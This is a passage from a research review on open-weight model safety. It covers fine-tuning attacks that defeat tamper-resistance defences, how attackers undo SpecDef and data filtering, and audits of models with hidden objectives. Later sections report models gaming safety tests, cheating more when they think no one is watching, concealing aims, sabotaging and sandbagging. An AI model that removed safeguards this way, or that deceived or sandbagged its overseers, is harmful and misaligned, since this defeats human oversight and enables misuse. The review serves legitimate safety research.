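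In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much delay ten older defences add by fine-tuning on biosecurity material until the model scored 60%. Domenic Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise, so the poor result for that method does not come from a rival. The table gives the average number of steps this took at four learning rates for some of the models.

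| Model | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| Circuit breakers | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| TAR | Not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

TAR made the attack take three to seven times longer at the three higher learning rates. Some of that delay reflects a lower starting score, 29% compared with 48% for the undefended model. An attacker who tested TAR only at the lowest learning rate would conclude that it works, but could complete the attack in 66 steps by raising the rate.

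### Protection at the expense of ability

TAR kept some protection in TamperBench, the common test described earlier. The released TAR model's worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama's, the largest improvement reported for any of the five released defences. But it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Roughly 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Poorer answers also lower the harmfulness score, so some of the reduction in harmfulness may reflect a less capable model rather than a more resistant one.

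Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. Four defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level on both post-trained models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, no better than guessing, and average harmfulness still reached at least 0.70. The team's own version of TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one Llama model and had no effect on the other two.

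*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) reached a similar view of TAR using a different method. It checked 11 models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks, whereas most tests compare a model only before and after an attack. The repeated checks matter because a model that resists for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. At each check, *TamperTest* multiplied safety (the share of hazardous biology questions the model got wrong) by capability (its average accuracy on three general tests), then averaged the products over the attack.

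TAR came last, with an average safety score of 0.917 but an average capability score of only 0.144. Both figures are suspicious. A safety score of 0.917 means that the model got about 8% of the hazardous questions right. A model that simply didn't know the answers would get about 25% by guessing among the four options, so this one was probably failing to give usable answers to questions of any kind.

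The best of the three defended models used latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the model's activations during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway. It scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test, that difference is too small to mean much. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, which had no special defence, scored highest at 0.358.

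### Weaker attacks

Some defences did work against more restricted attackers. Hossain and colleagues designed a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. They tuned each defence against this attack, then searched again for the attack settings that worked best on the defended model.

Booster, which trains a model to be less sensitive to small harmful changes in its weights, cut harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the post-trained Llama. Tuning also reduced the loss of ability in five of six cases. When the researchers returned to full-strength fine-tuning, all these models scored at least 0.82 for harmfulness.

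### Making a model slow to train

Most of this work proceeds by trial and error, in which someone proposes a defence and someone else finds settings that break it. Rosati and colleagues tried to explain in general terms what makes a model hard to fine-tune, and to determine whether any defence of that kind could be secure.

Fine-tuning reduces a model's loss by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction given by the gradient, and the learning rate controls the size of each step. If the gradient changes abruptly, a large step can overshoot the minimum and increase the loss. A number called *L* limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights change, so it measures the sharpest curvature of the loss. For plain gradient descent, a safe learning rate is about 1/*L*, so higher curvature requires smaller steps and therefore more of them.

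Let *D* be the distance between the starting weights and the weights the attacker wants, and let ε be the remaining error that the attacker will accept. For plain gradient descent, Rosati and colleagues give the number of steps *k* as

*k* ≥ (*L* × *D* / ε)²

For Nesterov's method, which builds up momentum and has the best guarantee available to any method that uses only slopes, the number is

*k* ≥ √(2 × *L* × *D*² / ε) − 1

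Suppose 50 steps are enough to strip a model of its safeguards, and a defender makes *L* ten times larger. Under the first bound, the number of steps rises by a factor of 10², to 5,000. Under the second, it rises by a factor of √10, to about 160. To slow the second attacker a hundredfold, the defender would have to make *L* 10,000 times larger. These bounds describe how many steps are enough in the worst case, so a real attack could need fewer, but they show why the choice of training method matters so much.

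The formulas also suggest why a defender would work on *L*. Increasing *D* is difficult because a well-trained model is already close to weights that suit most tasks, including harmful ones. A defender could also try to trap the attacker's training in a poor local minimum of the loss, but these are rare in large networks and hard to find.

### Changing the weights without changing the outputs

Rosati and colleagues prove that a network's curvature depends on how strongly its individual weight matrices can stretch their inputs. A matrix's *singular values* measure this stretching in different directions. Increasing the largest singular values raises a lower bound on *L* if neighbouring layers are suitably aligned.

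Their method, SpecDef, does this without changing the model's answers. It picks a few layers, multiplies the largest singular values in each by a factor α, and inserts an extra layer that divides by the same factor. If *W* is the original matrix, *W*′ the modified one and *C* the extra layer, then *C* × *W*′ = *W*, so every input produces the same output as before, apart from rounding.

A network with just two weights shows why this disrupts training. Let the output be *u* × *v* × *x*, with *u* = 1 and *v* = 3, so that an input of 1 gives 3. Changing the weights to *u* = 0.001 and *v* = 3,000 leaves the output at 3. But raising *u* by 0.001 now doubles the output to 6, whereas in the first version it would only raise it to 3.003. If the error is the square of the difference between the output and some target, its curvature along *u* is 2*v*², which rises from 18 to 18 million. A training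 step size that worked for the first version is therefore far too large for the second.

The attacker can respond by lowering the learning rate, but only up to a point. Many language models stop learning below a rate of about 0.000001, because computers store weights with limited precision and such small changes have no effect. If α is large enough, any rate low enough to keep training stable is too low for the model to learn anything.

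Applying SpecDef to ten layers of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model takes less than 15 seconds. Scores on standard tests of ability changed by at most about one percentage point, even with α at a billion. Rosati and colleagues also applied SpecDef to five layers of a Llama model whose knowledge of hazardous biology they had suppressed. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning restored the knowledge in 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α at 10,000, the model collapsed within about 20 steps in every run, at every learning rate they tried. Attacks using training methods that adapt to curvature also failed once α was high enough.

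The defence was less dependable for refusals. When they set α to 10,000 and fine-tuned a Llama model on harmful conversations, at least one of three runs avoided collapse at most learning rates. Those runs reached the attacker's goal within about 20 steps, compared with 40 to 293 for the unmodified model. A moderate α can speed up the attack by making gradients larger without making training unstable. The attack failed in every run only when α was one million.

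SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, even though the freedom to adapt a model is one of the main reasons to publish its weights. A hospital that tried to adapt the model to its own records would trigger the same collapse as an attacker would.

An auditor can learn little about a model's tamper resistance from its behaviour. A model protected with SpecDef gives the same answers as the unprotected original, so no set of questions would tell them apart. Someone has to inspect the weights or try to fine-tune the model. For the same reason, any prompt that fooled the original model, including one with a prefilled answer, will also fool the protected one.

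### Why an informed attacker can undo it

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who recognizes SpecDef's extra layers can multiply each pair of matrices back together and recover the original model. They also prove that a whole class of such defences has a weakness that a defender can't fix by disguising the change.

The first part of the proof shows that a defender can raise *L* without limit only through the weight matrices. It assumes that inputs are limited in size and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices do no unusual stretching, which is roughly true of common networks. The second part shows that an attacker can reverse the increase by splitting each overstretched layer into *k* layers that share the stretching. This reduces a largest singular value of *M* to the *k*th root of *M*, and adds at most (*k* − 1) × *n* layers to a network with *n* layers.

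Suppose *M* is a million. Splitting each layer in two reduces *M* to 1,000, splitting it in three gives 100, and splitting it in six gives 10. If the defender squares *M*, to a trillion, the attacker has to split each layer into 12 instead of six to get back to 10. The attacker's model grows in proportion to *k*, the number of layers that replace each original layer, while the defender has to multiply *M* by 10 to force each increase of one in *k*. The attacker needs to understand the method but needs no secret information.

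In experiments on a Llama model with a single layer altered by SpecDef, one added layer undid an α of 100,000, and three undid an α of a billion. Attacks were harder when SpecDef protected every layer. On a small model with 360 million parameters, the attacker had to make the protected network about four times larger to undo an α of 100,000, and about ten times larger to undo an α of 10 million. One of these attacks raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A good home computer can easily handle that, but a tenfold increase would be a serious obstacle with a model that already fills a rack of specialized processors.

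The theorem applies to defences that use curvature to slow down training. TAR may partly belong to this group, since very high curvature would be expected to produce the exploding gradients that Qi and colleagues observed. The theorem does not rule out other kinds of defence. Rosati and colleagues mention hardware that runs only approved software, and forms of encryption that let people use a model without being able to read its weights. The theorem also does not settle how well a model resists tampering if it never learned the dangerous material, because the attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge as well as train quickly.

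### What an attack costs

Researchers usually report resistance in training steps, but steps are a poor measure of how hard an attack is, because one step might involve eight examples or 64, on a model of one billion parameters or 100 billion. Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. By that standard, the difference between 10 steps on an undefended Llama and 66 on a TAR model is negligible. The money, time, skill and data that an attacker needs would be more informative measures, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether suitable data is hard enough to obtain to be a real barrier. An attacker can also choose the easiest method available, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that a user who runs the model at home may not need to train it at all to get around its safeguards.

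Qi and colleagues compare safeguards to household safes. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating is useful because it specifies both the attacker and the time. Defences for models could carry similar ratings. But unlike a burglar who opens one safe, a person who removes a model's safeguards can post the result for everyone to use. A defence that stops 99% of would-be attackers may therefore do little to limit misuse if the remaining 1% share their work. For widely shared models, a defence should be judged by the resources that the most capable person willing to publish would need to defeat it.

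The case for these defences is stronger when nobody is trying to defeat them. A business that fine-tunes a model on customer emails has no wish to remove its refusals, won't search through 40 settings for the most harmful result, and will probably give up if training goes wrong. Qi and colleagues and Rosati and colleagues both distinguish preventing such accidents from resisting a determined attacker. TamperBench provides some evidence of a benefit. After harmless fine-tuning, a model protected by CRL, a relative of circuit breakers, had an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. The two were equal under malicious tampering. But developers can't assume that a defence against attackers will also prevent accidents, since fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples undid much of RepNoise's protection.

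Companies that sell fine-tuning of closed models may have the most to gain. They can limit how long a customer trains, screen the examples, and test the result before anyone uses it. A customer who slips a few harmful examples past the screening is much like the attacker in Hossain and colleagues' weakened test, which used 64 steps and 2% harmful data. In that test, Booster brought harmfulness on Qwen3-8B down to 0.07.

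## Does it help to keep dangerous material out of training?

If a model never learned how to make a virus more infectious, nobody can get it to explain how by stripping its refusals. This is the argument for filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data. TAR and similar defences instead try to suppress knowledge the model already has, and much of that knowledge tends to come back.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026, first posted in August 2025) is the most detailed public test of filtering. Its filtered models withstood much more fine-tuning than earlier defences had. But an attacker who has suitable data can still undo the filtering with few resources, and filtering has done little to protect refusals.

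### The filter and its effect

O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract technical terms from papers on hazardous biology. The final list had about 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, an article by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project. Software searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two, which was over 90% of the total. A small classifier then determined which of the remaining documents to remove. The text search takes very little computing, and because it cleared most documents, the classifier used only about 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

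The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied only the data. For the "strong filter" model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% to 9% of the total. For the "weak filter" model, they used the classifier in the last 50 billion tokens, where it kept about half of the documents that the word search had flagged.

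O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with the biology questions from WMDP, the test Tamirisa and colleagues had used for TAR. This test can be gamed, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the answer options, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strong-filter model 34.7% and the weak-filter model 33.9%.

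Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. In a harder version of the test, where the models rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The weak-filter model scored 44.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the unfiltered model scored 45.7%.

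### How much fine-tuning it withstood

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers, including the papers the test questions were based on. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. A model protected by circuit breakers returned to the unfiltered model's score after a small part of this training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the circuit breakers, but it taught the filtered models nothing about hazardous biology.

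This was a large improvement on the several hundred steps that outsiders had confirmed for other defences. But the filtered model still acquired some of the dangerous knowledge, only more slowly, so Casper went too far when he said in a University of Oxford announcement that it "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". EleutherAI calls the models tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust, and does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data.

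The computing for such an attack is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50, and that an attacker who already had the data could reverse the filter for under $100. O'Brien and colleagues think the data is the real obstacle. WMDP's developers spent over $200,000 on its questions and papers, and a dangerous collection might be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute.

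In some fields, the data left out of training is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out viral proteins. Filtering harmed larger models more and was more expensive to undo as models grew. Yet even for their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning on the missing sequences from a public database restored the lost performance for at most about $80.

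A developer can also use the removed documents to train against the unwanted knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. After every 50 ordinary steps of pre-training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how many tokens of medical fine-tuning it took to make the model predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, it took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from three times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. But 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the amount used in pre-training.

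Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens here but held through 305 million in the biology test, and the two tests measured different things. Learning to predict the next word of a medical article is probably much easier than learning to answer expert questions, so resistance figures mean little unless the reader knows which test produced them.

Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from training. The model then scored 81% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without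 these measures. It was still better at this than Moonshot's previous model.

### Putting the missing text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

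Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model prevented this, because they disrupt the model's processing of the topic wherever the text comes from. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

In 2025 this weakness seemed minor to Kyle O'Brien, who led the work, because an attacker who could find the right paper could read it without the model's help. In autumn 2026, he wrote on the forum LessWrong that this was a mistake (O'Brien, 2026). He knows how to program, but AI agents that run his experiments still help him a great deal, and they might similarly help an attacker who has the papers. He now worries that *Deep Ignorance* gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering, and considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models.

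### Whether missing information guarantees slow relearning

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, framed in terms of mutual information. This measures how much knowing one thing, such as a model's weights, reduces uncertainty about another, such as the contents of a set of harmful documents. If a developer leaves those documents out of training entirely, the mutual information can be zero. The paper proves that even zero mutual information does not guarantee slow relearning.

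They give an example of a model with a single weight, *a*. The input *x* is either 1 or −1, the right answer is *x* itself, and the model's output is *a* × *x*. If the developer releases the model with *a* = 0, the output is always 0 and carries no information about the answer. The error is ½(*a* − 1)², and its slope at *a* = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and the model gets every answer right. A filtered language model may similarly need little further training to learn the dangerous material if it has already learned most of the underlying ordinary biology.

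The speed of relearning also depends on how the weights are arranged. Some changes to the weights, like SpecDef's, alter how fast a model learns without altering its outputs or the mutual information. An attacker can choose the arrangement in which the model learns fastest, so a guarantee based on mutual information alone could be no stronger than the resistance of that arrangement.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on the strong-filter and unfiltered models, which O'Brien and colleagues had published and invited others to attack. A language model calculates how much each earlier word matters to the current one by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Rosati and colleagues multiplied the weights that produce the queries by a factor α and divided the weights that produce the keys by α, so the products stayed the same. They then fine-tuned each model for 293 steps on 1,172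 of the WMDP biology questions and held back another 100 for testing.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions | Median steps to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, α = 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, α = 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling the filtered model removed its disadvantage on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model made it slower to learn than the filtered one, although it had seen all the hazardous material. A gap in relearning speed alone is therefore poor evidence of how much a filter has removed. An attacker can rescale a model in a single pass over the weights, with no extra data.

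The experiment does not show how much of the filter's protection survives rescaling. On questions the models had not trained on, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower than the unfiltered one, a difference of only six answers out of 100. Rosati and colleagues also did not try to speed up the unfiltered model. If rescaling helped it as much, filtering would still leave a gap between the two.

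Each result averages three runs that differed only in the order of the training examples, on one filtered model and one unfiltered model. Three runs can show that the order didn't produce the whole effect, but not whether the effect would appear with other models, filters or subjects. The attack also differed considerably from the original one. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for 10,000 steps and removed the questions that models could answer by shortcuts. Rosati and colleagues trained on the test's own type of question and kept the shortcuts in, so some of the improvement could come from learning to spot likely answers, such as the longest one, rather than from learning biology.

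In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues dismiss the original resistance as an artifact of how the weights were arranged. Their evidence supports the narrower claim they make in their discussion, that removing information cannot by itself certify resistance. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly. O'Brien's later doubts about the original paper concern fine-tuning and text in the prompt, not rescaling.

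### Missing knowledge and trained dispositions

Even a perfect filter would protect only against the use of particular knowledge, whereas a value safeguard is a disposition that governs what a model does with the knowledge it has. Developers can find and remove most facts about enhancing viruses because those facts appear in a small share of documents. But complying with a harmful request takes little more than following instructions, which a model learns from a huge range of harmless text, so filtering out dangerous material does not remove that ability.

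The evidence so far fits this distinction. Casper and colleagues conclude in their review of work on open-weight models that filtering out whole fields of science can produce durable safeguards, but filtering aimed at toxicity or refusals has not. Safeguards from filtering out narrow scientific topics have not lasted either. Filtering had little effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss, so results seem to depend on the details.

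O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two models with 1.7 billion parameters from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), the project that produced SafeLM. One was trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After 1,218 steps of harmful fine-tuning that adjusted all the weights, the ordinary model scored 0.55 for harmfulness and the filtered one 0.56. The filtered model was also easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of harmful answers, scoring 0.85 against the ordinary model's 0.67.

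Removing bad examples may even make good behaviour harder to teach. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compared models trained on clean text with models whose pre-training data was 10% toxic. The models trained on toxic data produced more toxic text at first, but after prompting or activation adjustments, they were less toxic than the clean-trained models given the same kinds of treatment. A model may need to recognize toxic language to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is true of dispositions but not of precise scientific knowledge.

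Developers can also add examples of good behaviour to pre-training data, as well as removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well to the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models' score on a measure of misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but did not erase it. However, ordinary post-training is a much milder test than a deliberate attempt to remove the good behaviour.

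Several projects have found that safety measures during pre-training help protect against accidental weakening of safeguards. In *Safety Pretraining*, models that had learned about safety from the start became only slightly easier to misuse after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The increase was much larger in models given safety training only at the end. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that, under standard settings, starting such measures 20% to 60% of the way through pre-training often worked best. The benefit was clearest after harmless fine-tuning.

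*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) provides the best evidence for a disposition that also resists attack. It tested models trained to assess regularly whether what they are writing is safe. Harmful fine-tuning quickly erased this habit when models had learned it only in post-training, but the habit lasted longer and attacks succeeded less often when they had also learned it in pre-training. This suggests that earlier training can slow the loss of a safeguard, but it is far from showing that the safeguard would survive a determined attacker. Even without fine-tuning, someone running their own copy of the model could probably stop it from writing its safety assessments.

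## What can outsiders verify only with access to weights, code and training records?

A model that never learned about dangerous viruses can give the same answers as one that learned about them and was then trained to claim ignorance. Someone who can only send prompts may be unable to tell the two apart, although a little fine-tuning would probably reveal the second model's knowledge. In 2024, Casper and colleagues used gaps like this to argue against audits that rely only on prompting. Later experiments mostly support their argument, although in the best-known comparison of access levels, auditors surprisingly got more from the training data than from the weights.

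### The case against black-box audits

When a chatbot declines a request, an outside tester can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. Someone who stole the weights would get the model's own tendency to refuse, but not the filter. A developer who knows which tests are coming can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Testers can't rely on the model's explanations of its decisions, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached those decisions.

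An auditor with access to gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt would make the model more likely to comply. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way, with researchers working out the prompts on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed ones. An auditor can also alter the activations directly, which may reveal failures that no tester would think to write a prompt for.

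Examining a model's internals might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't. Casper and colleagues suggest checking whether a classifier can tell from the model's activations if the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. But a capable model's activations probably do encode such an obvious fact, so this test would seldom rule out pandering.

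Training records can also show that a developer took shortcuts, such as collecting human ratings from an unrepresentative group. Researchers have found hateful and sexual material, including images of child abuse, in widely used training datasets whose compilers had overlooked it. If a developer reports fixing a fault, an auditor can judge the fix better with the weights from before and after it and the examples used to make it.

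Not everyone accepts that auditors need this much access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box tests have the advantages of working on any kind of model and being easy to repeat. In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a professional auditor of algorithms complains that the case for deeper access comes from academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. This objection is fair for many audits. For example, an auditor can learn a lot about whether a hiring tool favours men by submitting matched applications. But claims about a model's values often concern behaviour that is rare or that the model conceals, and queries provide much weaker evidence about such behaviour.

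| Access | A claim about values it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The system refuses these requests when people phrase them in these ways | Rare triggers, and behaviour outside tests |
| Activations and gradients | Refusals hold up against prompts designed to defeat them, and the model isn't treating the audit as a test | What an unfamiliar internal signal means |
| Fine-tuning a scratch copy | The model lacks a dangerous ability, rather than declining to use it | Abilities that the auditor's examples fail to bring out |
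| Weights from before and after a repair | The developer corrected a fault and not just its known symptoms | Faults that both versions share |
| Training data and code | The developer trained the model on its published principles, and nobody added material promoting another aim | What the model learned from the data, and whether the records are complete |
| Internal test results and staff | The company reported its bad results as well as its good ones | Problems the company never looked for |

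### Models that recognize tests

Since 2024, models have become much better at noticing when someone is testing them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognized a web research benchmark and decrypted its answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

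Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, and anyone who can read the reasoning can see this. But *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models in scenarios designed to tempt them into misconduct and found that most almost never mentioned such a suspicion. A model that doesn't mention one may still distinguish tests from real use internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the activations of six open-weight models and found that all of them represented the two differently at some layers.

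Anthropic uses tools that read its models' internals to check whether awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. An investigator reviews each audit transcript with these tools, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far that awareness shaped what the model did. A score of 6 or more means the investigator could connect the awareness to a concrete choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Nobody could have produced these figures from outputs alone. However, cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the good results.

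Testers can measure part of that effect without any special access. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one task, and the author calls it tentative. It also measures only the effect of telling the model about the test. If a model has already guessed that it is being tested, a tester who can only write prompts has no sure way to change that belief.

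Someone who can change a model's activations may be able to stop it from behaving differently when it recognizes a test. Hua (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to use type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, more often when it recognized a test than otherwise. Adjusting the model's activations suppressed this recognition, and it then behaved in tests as it did in ordinary use. However, type hints are harmless, and the researchers knew what behaviour to look for, which a real auditor would not.

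*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on how much test awareness distorts safety results in general. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, the same kind of edit had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. An audit by conversation may therefore be accurate for some models and badly misleading for others, and the auditor needs access to a model's internals to determine whether its results are reliable.

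### Searching for a hidden objective

The best-known experiment on access levels comes from Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim was to cater to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers trained the model on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes whether or not it belongs there. They then trained it to cater to 47 of these preferences. It also catered to the other five, which suggests that it had learned to cater to reward models in general. The same training taught it not to admit this aim.

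| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but without one kind of interpretability tool | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | No | Over 70 |

The hours given for the successful teams are the time they took to discover that the model had learned about the invented preferences. Team 3 worked without a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate patterns that people can often interpret. A researcher on team 1 used one to enter a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which patterns became active, and found one connected with biases in reward models. The training text linked to that pattern led the team to the answer in 90 minutes.

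Team 3 had the weights but never used them. They prefilled the model's answers with the opening of a fake private scratchpad in which the model was planning what not to mention. After hundreds of tries, they noticed repeated references to reward models and to an Oxford study, and they planned to search the training data for those terms. They found the invented documents slightly sooner by chance, when a fictional name they had noticed turned up in one of them.

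This is strong evidence that access to training records helps, and much weaker evidence that access to weights does. Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced the tool in team 1's solution. No team had the weights without the data, so the experiment can't show what a team could have achieved with weights alone. The teams also differed in size and background, and team 4, the only one made up entirely of people from outside Anthropic, had one day less for the second part of the exercise.

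The data may have made the search unrealistically easy, because the documents about the invented preferences described them openly, even though they made up only one in 10,000. A real unwanted aim might arise from thousands of ordinary examples that never mention it. But the researchers had also deliberately trained the model not to reveal its aim, so questioning it may have been harder than usual. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a similar model so that others can try their own methods.

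### Later auditing games

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared many more tools, using 56 models and an AI agent as the auditor. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and had been trained not to confess it. The agent could make up to ten guesses. With ordinary conversation, it found the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this above 50% without access to the models' internals, by using a second model to write many varied prompts and collecting the answers.

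Tools that read a model's internals did worse on average but occasionally found what other methods missed. In one group of models, conversation never exposed a habit of quietly arguing against AI regulation, but the agent found it 88% of the time with a tool that answers questions about a model's activations. More often, the agent failed to make use of helpful evidence, because it tried a good tool a few times and then went back to conversation, or because it followed a false lead. Better tools may therefore not help much until auditors, whether human or AI, learn to use them.

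Ordinary customers of many systems cannot use some of the "black-box" tools here. One made the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and another had it write the user's side of a conversation. The second exposed a model that gave glowing feedback only to Anthropic's researchers, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. A company can decline to offer such functions, so an outsider with a standard account could do worse than these results suggest.

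In a behavioural audit described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor spent up to two hours with about 2,100 automatically generated transcripts and correctly distinguished three models trained to sabotage Anthropic from two harmless ones. The automated summaries and scores flagged only one of the three, because averaging over thousands of conversations obscured the incriminating transcripts from the other two.

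Nobody had trained these sabotaging models to hide from an audit or recognize one, so this was an easy case. The auditor also worked at Anthropic. The models mostly misbehaved on work that resembled Anthropic's own, and Treutlein and colleagues note that without such data they would be hard to tell from harmless models. An outsider who had never seen that work might not think to imitate it, even with unlimited queries. For some hidden behaviours, knowing where the developer uses a model could matter as much as access to its weights.

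The UK AI Security Institute tested a different kind of concealment, called *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One team built five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt included a password, and three were harmless but had distracting quirks. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, writing prompts and running classifiers on the models' activations. It found one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

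The investigators then had another 80 hours, with permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance on that test. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning was a good way to find out what a model could do, but it didn't reliably show whether the model had been sandbagging. It is therefore more useful for checking whether a model has expert knowledge of viruses than for checking its honesty.

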